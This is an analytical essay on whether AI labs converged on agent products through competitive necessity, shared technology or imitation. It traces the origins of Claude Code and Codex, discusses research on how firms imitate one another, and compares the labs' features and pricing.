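Suppose someone considers only two explanations, competitive necessity and herding, and thinks them equally likely. If launching was necessary, the labs would very probably have converged, so give convergence a probability of 0.9. Herding also makes firms act alike, so give it 0.8. After observing the convergence, the probability of necessity is:

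(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

Together, the launches have moved the person's estimate from 50 percent to about 53 percent. The inputs are invented, but the change will be small whenever the two explanations predict convergence about equally well.

Applying the same update once for each of the six labs would be a mistake. It would raise the probability to 67 percent by treating six related decisions as separate pieces of evidence, which is Galton's problem again.

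A defender of necessity could argue that 0.8 is too high. If herding produced convergence this close only 30 percent of the time, the probability that agents were inevitable would rise to 75 percent. However, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI will transform society itself creates pressure to be first. So labs could converge because their leaders believed agents were inevitable, whether or not they were right.

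Simultaneous launches are better evidence against the idea that agents depended on one lab's unique talent. If no other lab could have built an agent for years, several launches within a few months would be very surprising. They would be less surprising if the other labs could quickly copy the first one. The launches are therefore reasonable evidence that several labs could build agents by 2025, but weaker evidence that several would have thought of selling them on their own.

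The most useful evidence for separating necessity from herding would come from a frontier lab that chose not to launch. Suppose such a lab had a 90 percent chance of losing many customers under necessity and a 30 percent chance under herding. The probability of necessity would then rise from 53 percent to about 77 percent if the lab lost them, and fall to about 14 percent if it kept them. One clear case would be stronger evidence than another dozen launches. Apple isn't a good test, because it never chose to stay out.

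Records of how labs decided to launch would also help. They would support necessity if they showed that a lab launched after its own customers began leaving for a rival's agent, and herding if they showed that the lab had no such information and relied mainly on its competitors' announcements.

If one leading lab retreated from agents and others soon followed, that would also point to herding. The withdrawals of Operator and Project Mariner don't test this, because both products had successors.

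Proof that every lab began working on agents before hearing about the others' projects would suggest that they weren't copying each other. It would not show that agents were inevitable, because a shared technical advance would explain the timing equally well.

### Replies to Mechanize

The replies to Barnett and colleagues mostly concern their account of history and whether it supports their prediction. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares their position to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination, because it treats the future as fixed and frees the people who hasten it from blame. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI meant to act for individuals and help them remain economically useful.

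Drago's best historical example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that distant civilisations developed separately. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts.

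Drago also gives examples of societies choosing what to develop. Governments and investors supported renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost, as it now does. AI also benefited from decisions that didn't obviously maximise profit, such as the donations that founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If such choices brought AI forward by decades, as Drago believes, other choices could have delayed it or changed its form.

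He also asks why Mechanize needs to persuade engineers to work on automation if it is inevitable. This point is weaker, because Barnett and colleagues can answer that they consider automation inevitable but not its timing, so hiring engineers would still affect how soon it happens.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller takes a position between the two. Keller believes that technology largely shapes society, but notes that water can stay in lakes and glaciers for a very long time before it reaches the sea. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but how each country left mattered. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if agents were certain to arrive eventually, a delay could give people time to prepare.

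Other objections concern chance and circumstance. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, and his decision may have prevented a nuclear war. His case is evidence that one person can change history, but weaker evidence that one person can prevent an invention. Movable type is a more relevant example. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it was far harder to use with thousands of characters than with a short alphabet, so it had a much greater effect in Europe.

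Barnett and colleagues can reasonably answer much of this, because they claim that technology follows a fixed course only "to a first approximation" and they allow for delays. One missing use of the wheel doesn't refute a general tendency, especially if handcarts offered no overwhelming advantage. Renewable energy fits their account fairly well, because they accept that societies can choose between technologies when good substitutes exist.

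This defence is open to Drago's most serious objection, that nothing could prove the theory wrong. A defender can count any technology that appears as confirmation and explain any that doesn't by saying that its advantage wasn't large enough or that too little time has passed. Barnett and colleagues could meet this objection by naming in advance the technologies that offer a decisive advantage and saying how long the world would have to go without one for the theory to fail, but they set no such limit when they discuss cloning.

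Barnett and colleagues' economic argument is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require independent inventors. If agents are worth far more to customers than tools, companies will copy each other's agents quickly. Proof that the labs copied one another would therefore not refute their forecast that systems which replace workers will outcompete systems which help them. It would only remove the simultaneous launches as extra evidence for that forecast.

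The launches of 2024 to 2026 are poor evidence for that forecast. Operator left approvals and passwords to the user, so it was closer to an assistant than to a replacement for a worker. A better test would be whether customers who can buy both kinds of system keep paying for the assistant or the replacement.

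## Did the labs arrive at agents independently?

Anthropic and OpenAI had both started work on coding agents before either released one, so neither lab got the idea from the other's product. But their work wasn't independent, because they trained their models in similar ways, tested them on the same benchmarks and hired from the same small pool of people.

### How models became able to act

The technical explanation for agents starts with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Before this stage, a language model has mostly learned to predict text, so it can write code that looks right but doesn't work. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write working code.

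Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and a program runs the project's tests on each one. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. In a method that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published in 2024, training depends on the difference between each score and that average:

advantage = score − average score of the group

The two successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures have −0.25. (DeepSeek also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.) Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failures less likely, without anyone having to show the model a correct fix.

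If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can help. This may partly explain why the labs reached agents so close together. Early models almost never finished a long task, so there was little to reward. Once models could finish some long tasks, any lab that used the method could train them to finish more.

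Coding is the easiest kind of task to score. Tests run quickly, a computer can reset the project for the next attempt, and public code repositories contain huge numbers of bugs along with their fixes. Booking a restaurant table is harder to practise because the website keeps changing and the bookings are real. Research reports are harder to score because their quality is partly a matter of opinion.

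Even code is only partly checkable. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Codex Team*, Codex product lead Alexander Embiricos recalls showing his former start-up's code to Hanson Wang, who helped train the model behind Codex. Wang asked where the unit tests were, since the agent uses these small automatic checks to verify its work, but the code had none. Wang's team had to generate realistic training environments, which are working copies of software projects where an agent can run commands and see what happens.

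Coding agents also needed to do more than pass tests. Wang says OpenAI's earlier models could beat almost everyone at the company in programming competitions, but often wrote code that a professional team wouldn't accept. So for the 2025 Codex agent, OpenAI trained its o3 model further, using reinforcement learning, to match the preferences of professional engineers. Embiricos compares this extra training to a graduate's first three years in a job.

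When a reasoning model such as o3 is scored only on its final answer, training favours any reasoning steps that make a correct answer more likely, such as splitting the problem into parts, checking a result and abandoning an approach that has failed. An agent needs the same abilities. If the model can also run commands while it works, each command's output becomes part of the text it reasons about, so it can use an error message to choose what to try next.

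Correcting errors matters most on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the task, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95 percent per step, an agent finishes a 50-step task about 8 percent of the time, but at 99 percent it finishes about 61 percent of the time. An agent that makes a mistake on 5 percent of steps but fixes four out of five of them also finishes about 61 percent of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible.

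At its launch in May 2025, Codex could still spend at most 30 minutes on a task, and Wang says it sometimes returned a message that it didn't have enough time.

A long task can also easily exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude Code deals with this by automatically summarising earlier work, while OpenAI trained a model released in November 2025 to do so itself, according to Willison (2026), in *26 posts tagged “codex-cli”*. We would expect different solutions to the same problem if a shared technical advance, and not copying, had led the labs to agents.

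The labs did release reasoning models at about the same time. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released their own by the end of February 2025. However, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code began on a non-reasoning model.

### How Claude Code began

Anthropic had a coding agent before Claude Code. Every's *Transcript* of an interview with Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, and Cat Wu, who ran its product side, describes an internal research project called Clide. It was slow and took about a minute to start. When Cherny joined Anthropic, a colleague rejected his first code change because he had written it by hand. Cherny then gave the task to Clide, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it produced a nearly correct version in about five minutes.

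Cherny said on The Light Cone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, that his own prototype dates to September 2024. He wanted to learn how to use Anthropic's programming interface, so he built a small chat program that ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. He chose the terminal because he was working alone and didn't want to design a user interface. He then used an example from Anthropic's documentation to let the model run commands, and asked it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a script that looked up the song in his music player.

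Two days after finishing the first version, Cherny gave it to his team, and the next day he found a colleague using it to write code. It spread through the company without much promotion. At a launch review in November or December 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw the chart of internal use and asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) tells the same story, but Cherny is the source for that account too, so it isn't independent confirmation.

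According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, the argument for releasing Claude Code was that a tool employees relied on every day should probably exist outside the company too. The employees' reliance on it is a reason to think customers would like it, but doesn't show that Anthropic had to sell it, since employees could have kept using it privately. The release also suited Anthropic's plan, reported by Fortune (2026), to develop strong coding abilities first, try them out with technical customers, and then offer similar products to everyone else.

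Cherny doesn't cite rivals as a reason for the project. An interviewer asked whether the success of AI code editors such as Cursor had pressured him to build something similar. He said it hadn't, because his team didn't yet know what it wanted to build. He also said nobody had really built a product that used what the models could do. He overlooks Devin, Cognition's coding agent, which had been public for six months when he started.

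The state of the technology doesn't explain the launch date very well either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at using tools but, in Cherny's account, not very good at coding. Engineers first used the prototype to manage versions of their code, run routine commands and write tests. When Claude Code came out in February 2025, it wrote only about 10 percent of Cherny's code. He says Anthropic was building for the model it expected to have six months later.

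### How Codex began

OpenAI was working on AI for programming long before Anthropic began work on Claude Code. Its original Codex model, from 2021, powered GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed. Zeff (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Race to Catch Up to Claude Code*, reports that OpenAI then turned to ChatGPT and other models and didn't build a dedicated coding product.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch the new Codex, wrote *Reflections on OpenAI* three weeks after leaving the company. He says that in November 2024 OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025, and that three or four prototypes were circulating before the company decided to push for a launch. Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter, describes two of the early projects. One ran in the terminal and quickly gained about 50 users inside OpenAI, but it wasn't really an agent, because the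 software selected the relevant code and the model tried to solve the problem in one attempt. The other was an agent that gathered the information it needed on its own.

By February 2025, staff were using several of these tools, and French-Owen remembers feeling pressure to launch. He took the sudden growth in AI coding tools on the market as a sign that the models had become really useful. OpenAI then merged two teams, and about 17 people took Codex from the first line of code to launch in seven weeks. They worked most weekends, and five stayed up until four in the morning the night before it came out.

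The seven weeks cover only the last part of the work. French-Owen credits other teams at OpenAI with the reinforcement learning, the training data from people and the system for running code safely. The new team built the product around these and adapted a model to edit code. A lab that already had a model like o3 could turn it into a product very quickly, but a company without one couldn't have done so in seven weeks.

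Codex came out on 16 May 2025, so work on it must have begun around the end of March, about a month after Anthropic previewed Claude Code. The table shows what each lab had done by the time the other made its main decisions.

| Step | Date | The other lab's coding agent at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff use Clide | Before Sept 2024 | Not released |
| Cherny builds his prototype | Sept 2024 | Not released |
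| OpenAI sets a goal of launching a coding agent | Nov 2024 | Prototype in use inside Anthropic |
| Anthropic holds its launch review | Nov or Dec 2024 | Planned for 2025 |
| OpenAI staff use several internal tools | By Feb 2025 | Preview released on 24 Feb |
| OpenAI builds Codex | Late March to mid-May 2025 | Already in preview |

OpenAI had therefore already decided to launch a coding agent when Claude Code appeared, but it built the one it launched after that. Claude Code may have affected OpenAI's pace and choice of features, but it can't have given OpenAI the original goal. Anthropic released its preview before OpenAI released any coding agent.

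The table compares only two labs, and both could see other companies' agents, including Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules. The dates also come from people's memories. French-Owen wrote within months of the events, but Cherny spoke more than a year after them, when Claude Code was already a great success and a story of accidental invention had become attractive.

### What the labs share

French-Owen says OpenAI paid close attention to Meta, Google and Anthropic, and he was sure they were all doing the same. The labs would have had a lot in common even if they hadn't watched each other.

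Much of the basic research was public. In 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. Most agents still work roughly this way. OpenAI didn't publish the details of how it trained o1, but releasing the model showed other labs that the approach worked. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed description of how it had trained its own reasoning model.

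The labs also measured progress on the same benchmarks. In SWE-bench, which a Princeton-led team released in 2023, a model gets a real bug report from a software project and has to change the code to fix it. A program then checks whether the tests that used to fail now pass, and whether the other tests still pass. Reinforcement learning needs almost exactly this kind of task, so labs could use the benchmark's design for training as well as use the benchmark to compare their models. OSWorld tests computer use in a similar way, with tasks in ordinary programs and a script that checks the computer's final state.

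A shared benchmark can make labs look more alike than they are. In November 2025, Willison compared the latest models from three labs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in the terminal.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | 58.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 42.8% |
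| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 54.2% |

The scores are less than two points apart on the first test and more than fifteen points apart on the second. The scores on SWE-bench Verified may be close partly because every lab had been trying to do well on it for over a year. In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer considered that benchmark a good measure of coding ability, partly because frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

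Labs also buy training material from some of the same suppliers. Companies like Mercor and Surge AI sell data and expert work to several labs, and start-ups now build training environments for them. The founders of one such start-up, Mechanize, argue that agents are inevitable. If two labs buy similar environments, their models will tend to improve at similar tasks at about the same time, even if neither lab knows what the other has bought.

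People also move between the labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Shunyu Yao, an author of both ReAct and SWE-bench, joined OpenAI in 2024 to work on agents. Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* reports that Wu and Cherny left Anthropic for Cursor in 2025 and soon came back, and that Wu later left again and joined OpenAI within days. Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026) reports that OpenAI also hired Peter Steinberger, who built OpenClaw. Wu and Steinberger joined OpenAI long after it launched Codex, so their moves can't explain why the labs launched agents so close together in 2025, although they could make later products more alike.

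Common standards make agents easier to build and more similar. The Model Context Protocol, which came from the same experimental team at Anthropic as Claude Code, is a standard for connecting models to tools. Connecting five models to 100 tools may take 500 separate connections without a standard but only 105 with one, because each model and each tool needs to support it only once. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, so rivals could use tools that developers had built for Claude. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced Skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent reads when it needs them. By December, OpenAI was using the same format in ChatGPT and Codex CLI, according to Willison.

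Finally, the labs can use each other's products. Scientific American reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product.

All of these connections raise the correlation between the labs, but at different stages. The published research and benchmarks came before the labs' coding agents, so they could have helped every lab reach the necessary capability. Skills, the access to Claude Code and most of the recent hiring came later, and better explain why the products became more similar after launch.

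### Similar abilities, different products

Judging by the builders' accounts, several labs would quite likely have developed coding agents without copying a particular rival. French-Owen says that unrelated teams within OpenAI often arrived at similar ideas, and that he saw about half a dozen versions of common software, including the loop that runs an agent. These teams weren't independent inventors, since they shared an employer and models. But if people keep building the same thing without being told to, the idea was probably fairly obvious once the models were good enough.

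The case that the models determined when the labs would sell agents is weaker. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates the biggest change in AI programming to late 2025 and attributes it to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models' release within weeks of each other fits a shared technical advance. But by then Anthropic's Claude Code had been out for nine months and OpenAI's Codex for about six. Both labs had launched these agents while their models were still unreliable, and Anthropic did so partly because it expected better models.

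The labs also chose different forms for their agents. Claude Code ran in the terminal on the user's own computer, mostly because Cherny had started there. OpenAI tried several forms before launching Codex as an agent that worked on its own computer in the cloud and returned a finished change. French-Owen calls this a gamble on programmers eventually treating agents like colleagues. When OpenAI later developed a desktop app for Codex, many companies were building on the code editor VS Code. Every's *Transcript* of an interview with two of the app's developers shows that they seriously considered using it too, but made a separate app. They decided to release it after it became popular inside OpenAI.

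However, developing a model is not entirely separate from selling a product. Codex combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison says the company trains Codex models together with the harness and designs the harness around how the models work. A lab that never released an agent might therefore fall behind on the model too, because it would learn less about how people use agents.

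A lab could learn a lot from its own staff, as Anthropic did for months before it released Claude Code. But employees aren't typical customers. Embiricos says many outside testers of an early version of Codex didn't find it very useful, even though people at OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff found it more useful because they gave it many tasks at once and kept whatever worked. OpenAI learned this from a limited test before the public launch, and changed how it introduced new users to Codex as a result.

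## How far did the labs copy one another?

Anthropic and OpenAI began work on their coding agents separately, but once both had released products, each often matched what the other sold. The labs probably copied names, features and prices from one another. There is much less evidence that any of them copied the decision to build an agent.

The reason for copying matters too, because a company that copies a rival to save some research is under less pressure to do so than one that copies to keep its customers.

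### Two reasons to copy a rival

Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, distinguish information-based from rivalry-based imitation. In the first, a firm copies another that seems to know something. A café owner who opens a branch in a new suburb because a big chain has just opened there is relying on the chain's market research. In the second, a firm copies a competitor to keep level with it or to limit the competition between them, as when a café owner tries to keep customers by cutting the price of coffee the day after the café next door does.

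Whom a firm copies can sometimes show outsiders whether it lacks information or is worried about a rival. A firm that lacks information follows whichever firm seems best informed, often a much larger one, and mostly when nobody knows whether a product will sell. A firm worried about a rival follows competitors of similar size and resources, even in a market that everyone understands.

Firms can resemble one another without imitating. In *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective*, Balzano and Giachetti (2026) count a move as quick or slow imitation only if a firm deliberately copies something comparable from an identifiable rival in its own industry, after a measurable delay. They call it diffusion when firms adopt an industry standard without following anyone in particular. The labs' support for the Model Context Protocol is probably closer to diffusion than to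 imitation.

Researchers also disagree about which firms imitate others and when. *Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review of the field, challenges the common assumptions that weak firms do the imitating and that uncertainty encourages it. The size of the labs and the state of the market can therefore suggest that one lab copied another, but they can't prove it.

### A test on Japanese soft drinks

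The same two researchers, Asaba and Lieberman, had already tried to tell the two kinds of imitation apart using real product launches. In *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (1999), they studied the Japanese soft drink industry, where companies launched about 980 new products a year and constantly copied each other.

They first measured how much the companies' product lines overlapped, using ten kinds of drink and the ten largest firms in Japan and in the United States. Their measure for any two firms works out as:

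overlap = drinks both firms sell / √(drinks the first sells × drinks the second sells)

Scores range from 0, for two firms with nothing in common, to 1, for two with identical lines. The average was 0.87 in Japan and 0.41 in the United States.

Honey drinks are an example of this copying. Nisshin Seiyu, a maker of edible oils with a small drinks business, launched the first one in 1985, and it caught on slowly. Suntory, a much better-known drinks company, launched its own in 1986. Many others followed, and 28 firms introduced honey drinks in 1989 alone.

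To find out whom firms were following, Asaba and Lieberman took monthly records of launches by 48 manufacturers between 1985 and 1991 from a trade journal. For each firm and month, they counted launches by other firms over the previous six months, because marketing staff had told them that copying a drink could take that long. They then fitted a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. In simplified form:

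log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × all other firms + b₂ × the five largest firms + b₃ × firms of similar size + b₄ × firms from the same industry + controls

Here *p* is the probability that a firm launches the product in a given month, and each term after *a* counts recent launches by that group. "Same industry" refers to a company's original business, such as beer or milk. If *b₂* is positive, firms are following the leaders, which suggests information-based imitation. If *b₃* or *b₄* is positive, they are following firms like themselves, which suggests rivalry. A positive *b₁* could mean either, or only that demand rose and all the firms noticed.

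The study controlled for the month because Japanese convenience stores change their shelves in March and September, when many launches occur. Google and Anthropic both hold developer conferences in May, which probably explains some of the cluster of coding agent launches in May 2025.

The results depended on whether the product was new.

| Recent launches by | Effect on a firm's first entry into a new kind of drink | Effect on launches in an established category |
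|---|---|---|
| The five largest firms | Entry more likely | No clear effect |
| Firms of similar size | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Firms from the same industry | No clear effect | Launch more likely |

Asaba and Lieberman conclude that firms entering an uncertain market mostly look to the leaders for information, while firms in an established market mostly respond to rivals like themselves. They admit that a firm may launch soon after another by coincidence, so their model can show similar behaviour but can't prove imitation.

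This model suggests that leaders set the direction at first, and that close rivals match each other once customers have shown what they want. The labs' behaviour is fairly consistent with that pattern, but there are too few frontier labs and launches (perhaps a dozen) to fit the model to AI agents.

### Deep Research

The research agents of early 2025 are a good example of copying in a new market. Three companies launched agents called Deep Research that did much the same job. According to the newsletter Why Try AI, Google launched its agent in December 2024, followed by the start-up Genspark on 27 January 2025 and OpenAI on 2 February.

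*The Inventors of Deep Research*, a Latent Space podcast interview with two of the people behind Google's version, credits them with creating the category. The transcript on Metacast describes about a dozen clones, including Perplexity's and xAI's. These appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Google's product had been out for almost eight weeks before OpenAI's without prompting anything similar.

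That sequence is close to the honey drinks, where most firms moved only after a prominent company had joined in. Google is prominent too, but other AI developers were watching OpenAI. OpenAI's product was also better in some ways. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* compared the two on the same question and noted that OpenAI used a reasoning model and Google did not. Axios' *ChatGPT's Deep Research is a promising intern* (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was telling people the product could do a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world. A smaller company could reasonably take this as a sign that research agents were worth building.

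Whether OpenAI copied Google is less clear. The shared name is fairly good evidence that OpenAI copied something, although "deep research" is also an obvious description of the product. OpenAI's training method is evidence of separate work. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* contrasts OpenAI's approach of training the model on the whole research task with systems that send a model through a fixed series of steps. OpenAI announced its product 53 days after Google released its own. That is enough time to choose a name but very little to plan, train and test a new kind of agent, so OpenAI's work probably began before Google's release.

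Staff moves don't explain the resemblance either. Aarush Selvan, who originated Google's version, now works at OpenAI, according to AI Engineer's *Aarush Selvan*, but he was still at Google when OpenAI launched its version.

### OpenAI changes course

By 2026, Claude Code had become a large business, so the labs knew that people wanted coding agents. If AI companies behave like soft-drink companies, rivalry should then have replaced information as their main reason for copying one another. OpenAI's executives described the situation in roughly those terms.

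The Wall Street Journal reported on 16 March 2026 that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff at a company meeting to concentrate on coding and business customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Quartz, citing the Journal, quotes her as calling Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and saying that OpenAI couldn't afford to be "distracted by side quests" and was acting as if it faced a "code red". Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing which projects to cut back.

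Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* lists the candidates, including the video app Sora, the Atlas browser, shopping tools, health features and hardware. OpenAI closed Sora soon afterwards.

Simo's remarks are much better evidence of a rival's influence than a pair of launch dates, because an executive named the rival and the company gave up other projects. OpenAI also had customers to protect. The Information reported that ChatGPT had become a multibillion-dollar business largely because programmers used it. Changing plans because a close competitor is winning over existing customers is a standard case of rivalry.

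OpenAI also had its own reasons to change course. It had sold developers access to its models since 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it was partly returning to an older business. It was also considering a stock market listing, and the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that rising costs had put it under pressure to show a more sustainable business model. Focusing on customers who pay predictably would have made sense even without Anthropic's example.

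OpenAI had also declared a "code red" in December 2025, that time because of Google's Gemini, and set other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI seems to respond to whichever rival is gaining on it, so its direction in March depended partly on which rival that happened to be.

The technology analyst Evans (2026) was sceptical of the new plan. He argued that nobody yet knew the right form for these products, and that OpenAI's side projects had been attempts to find something more durable than selling a model that competitors could match. If so, OpenAI was giving up part of its own search and relying on what Anthropic had found, which is closer to information-based imitation. The two motives are hard to separate because Claude Code's success both threatened OpenAI and showed it what customers would pay for.

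### Features and prices

In the following weeks, the two companies matched each other on many smaller things. The news site Infobae argued in late April that OpenAI had been copying Anthropic for months. Anthropic had Cowork, an agent that controls the user's desktop, and in April OpenAI gave Codex control of the desktop too. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users because of its hacking abilities, and seven days later OpenAI announced a cybersecurity model that it restricted for the same stated reason. OpenAI also introduced a $100-a-month ChatGPT plan with five times as much Codex use, which CNBC described as a direct response to Anthropic's Max plan.

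Infobae presents Codex as OpenAI's response to Claude Code. That goes too far, since OpenAI had already set a goal of launching a coding agent when Claude Code came out. The article also makes a case about OpenAI, so it leaves out times when Anthropic followed, as it did with its research agent.

The next exchange was about customers. Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) reports that on 13 May OpenAI offered businesses two months of free Codex if they switched from another coding tool. The offer applied only to people not already on an OpenAI business plan. Codex could also search a programmer's computer for a Claude Code set-up and import it, including instruction files, connections to tools and up to 30 days of past sessions. Within hours of the offer, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50 percent until 13 July.

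| What the follower matched | First company | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name Deep Research | Google, Dec 2024 | OpenAI | 53 days |
| Coding agent in the terminal | Anthropic, Feb 2025 | OpenAI, then Google | About 7 weeks, then 4 months |
| $100 monthly plan | Anthropic, Apr 2025 | OpenAI | About a year |
| Desktop control for a work agent | Anthropic, Jan 2026 | OpenAI | About 3 months |
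| Cybersecurity model for selected users | Anthropic, Apr 2026 | OpenAI | 7 days |
| Better terms for coding customers | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic | Hours |

The delays mostly reflect how hard each change was to make. A company can raise a usage limit in an afternoon, but giving an agent control of a desktop takes engineering and safety work. The $100 plan is an exception, because OpenAI could have introduced one at almost any time but waited a year. That suggests it felt little need to match the price until it was seriously worried about losing programmers.

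Some of these moves were not imitation. Anthropic answered free months with higher limits, a different offer that doesn't count as copying by Balzano and Giachetti's criteria. Both labs may have restricted their cybersecurity models because the models can help hackers, rather than because one lab copied the other. OpenAI also released a plugin that runs Codex inside Claude Code, in effect accepting that many programmers had chosen its rival's product.

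The import tool is stronger evidence of how similar the products had become. A program can transfer a team's skills and subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) only if the other product has equivalents. Tech Times reports that programmers using claude2codex, a separate open-source converter, found that most of their settings transferred and worked on the first try. Some of that compatibility came from shared standards, but two coding agents designed in isolation would probably not be so compatible.

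### Copying the decision or copying the form

A lab can decide independently to build an agent and still copy a rival's design. Google seems to have done this with coding agents. It announced Jules before Anthropic previewed Claude Code, so it can't have taken the idea of selling a coding agent from Claude Code. But Jules worked in the cloud, and Google later released Gemini CLI, which ran in the terminal like Claude Code.

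Rivals' use of the terminal is useful evidence of copying because Anthropic chose it somewhat arbitrarily. If rivals had been responding only to better models, we would expect more variety in where their agents ran.

This is weaker evidence that OpenAI copied, because it had already tried a terminal tool internally. Programmers also do much of their work in the terminal, so several companies could have built terminal tools without copying one another.

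A lab can also copy a form easily by adding it to a product it already has. Cass Business School's *Sincere flattery*, a summary of research on how fast firms copy technology, reports that firms copy technologies that replace existing ones more slowly than features that define what a product can do. This is probably because replacing a technology means reorganising production and retraining staff. Google didn't have to abandon Jules to offer a terminal agent, and OpenAI kept both versions of Codex.

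The best evidence of copying concerns the form the agents took, which matters least to whether agents were inevitable. If Google had never seen Claude Code, it would still have had a coding agent, although perhaps not one in the terminal. To show that a lab copied the decision to build an agent, we would need something like a memo showing that a company had no plans for one until a rival launched its own. The smaller companies that launched research agents in February 2025 may have copied that decision, but they weren't all frontier labs, and some may have started before their rivals launched.

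### Is fast copying a sign of necessity?

Someone who believes in competitive necessity can accept nearly all of this and argue that the labs copied one another because they had to. Balzano and Giachetti quote the marketing scholar Theodore Levitt, who wrote in 1966 that in many industries a company's survival and growth depend on quickly imitating an innovator's products. He added that imitation soon cuts everyone's profit margins, so slow imitators earn little. If programmers can move from Claude Code to Codex in a few clicks, a lab that takes six months to respond could lose many of them.

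The trouble is that companies also copy quickly when copying is cheap. Roughly, a firm will match a rival whenever:

chance of losing customers × value of those customers > cost of matching

Suppose a feature costs $1 million to copy, and without it a lab has a 10 percent chance of losing customers worth $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the lab should copy the feature, even though a company with billions in revenue would easily survive losing $20 million. Whenever copying costs little, a lab can have good reason to copy a feature it could survive without. Anthropic's higher usage limits therefore show that it cared about keeping programmers, but they are little evidence of whether it had to raise those limits.

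Expensive responses are better evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI's decision to cut projects it had spent heavily on suggests that its executives expected a serious loss if they carried on as before. But both companies had been selling coding agents for most of a year by then, so the decision was about how hard to compete in that market and doesn't show that OpenAI had to enter it.

Fast copying can also be a mistake. *Firms Imitate*, an anonymous review of Lieberman and Asaba's article, quotes their example of telecommunications companies in the late 1990s, which followed each other into laying optical fibre and ended up with far more capacity than anyone needed. In their view, many firms could have avoided losses by waiting until the market was less uncertain, though at the time each could have said it had no choice.

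One way to tell why a lab copied a product is to check whether the product had already earned money. If it hadn't, the lab was acting on a forecast or on its rival's reputation. OpenAI's changes in 2026 mostly followed products that were already selling well. But when OpenAI launched its deep research agent, Google had offered its own for less than eight weeks, as part of a general subscription, and could hardly have known what it was worth. The companies that followed OpenAI within three weeks knew even less about what such an agent was worth.

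Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered much from releasing a research agent late, which is some evidence against the claim that waiting for sales figures means waiting too long. It was the last of the three main American labs to release one, four months after Google, but its gains over the following year came from coding and business customers. According to Calcalist, it also stayed out of image and video generation altogether, despite the attention that OpenAI's Sora received.

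OpenAI is a better example for those who argue that agents were inevitable. It was the last of the three to announce a coding agent, and its own executives say it lost ground. But Quartz attributes the loss mainly to OpenAI running too many projects at once and moving computing power unpredictably between teams, so launching Codex a few months earlier might not have prevented it.

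## Did investors and a shared story set the direction?

Rival labs can end up with similar products without copying one another if they all believe the same story about where AI is going. In early 2025, before agents earned much money, AI companies and their investors were saying that agents would soon work alongside employees. This story probably helped the labs raise money and influenced what they called their products, but there is much less evidence that it made them build agents.

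### How sensible people follow each other into a mistake

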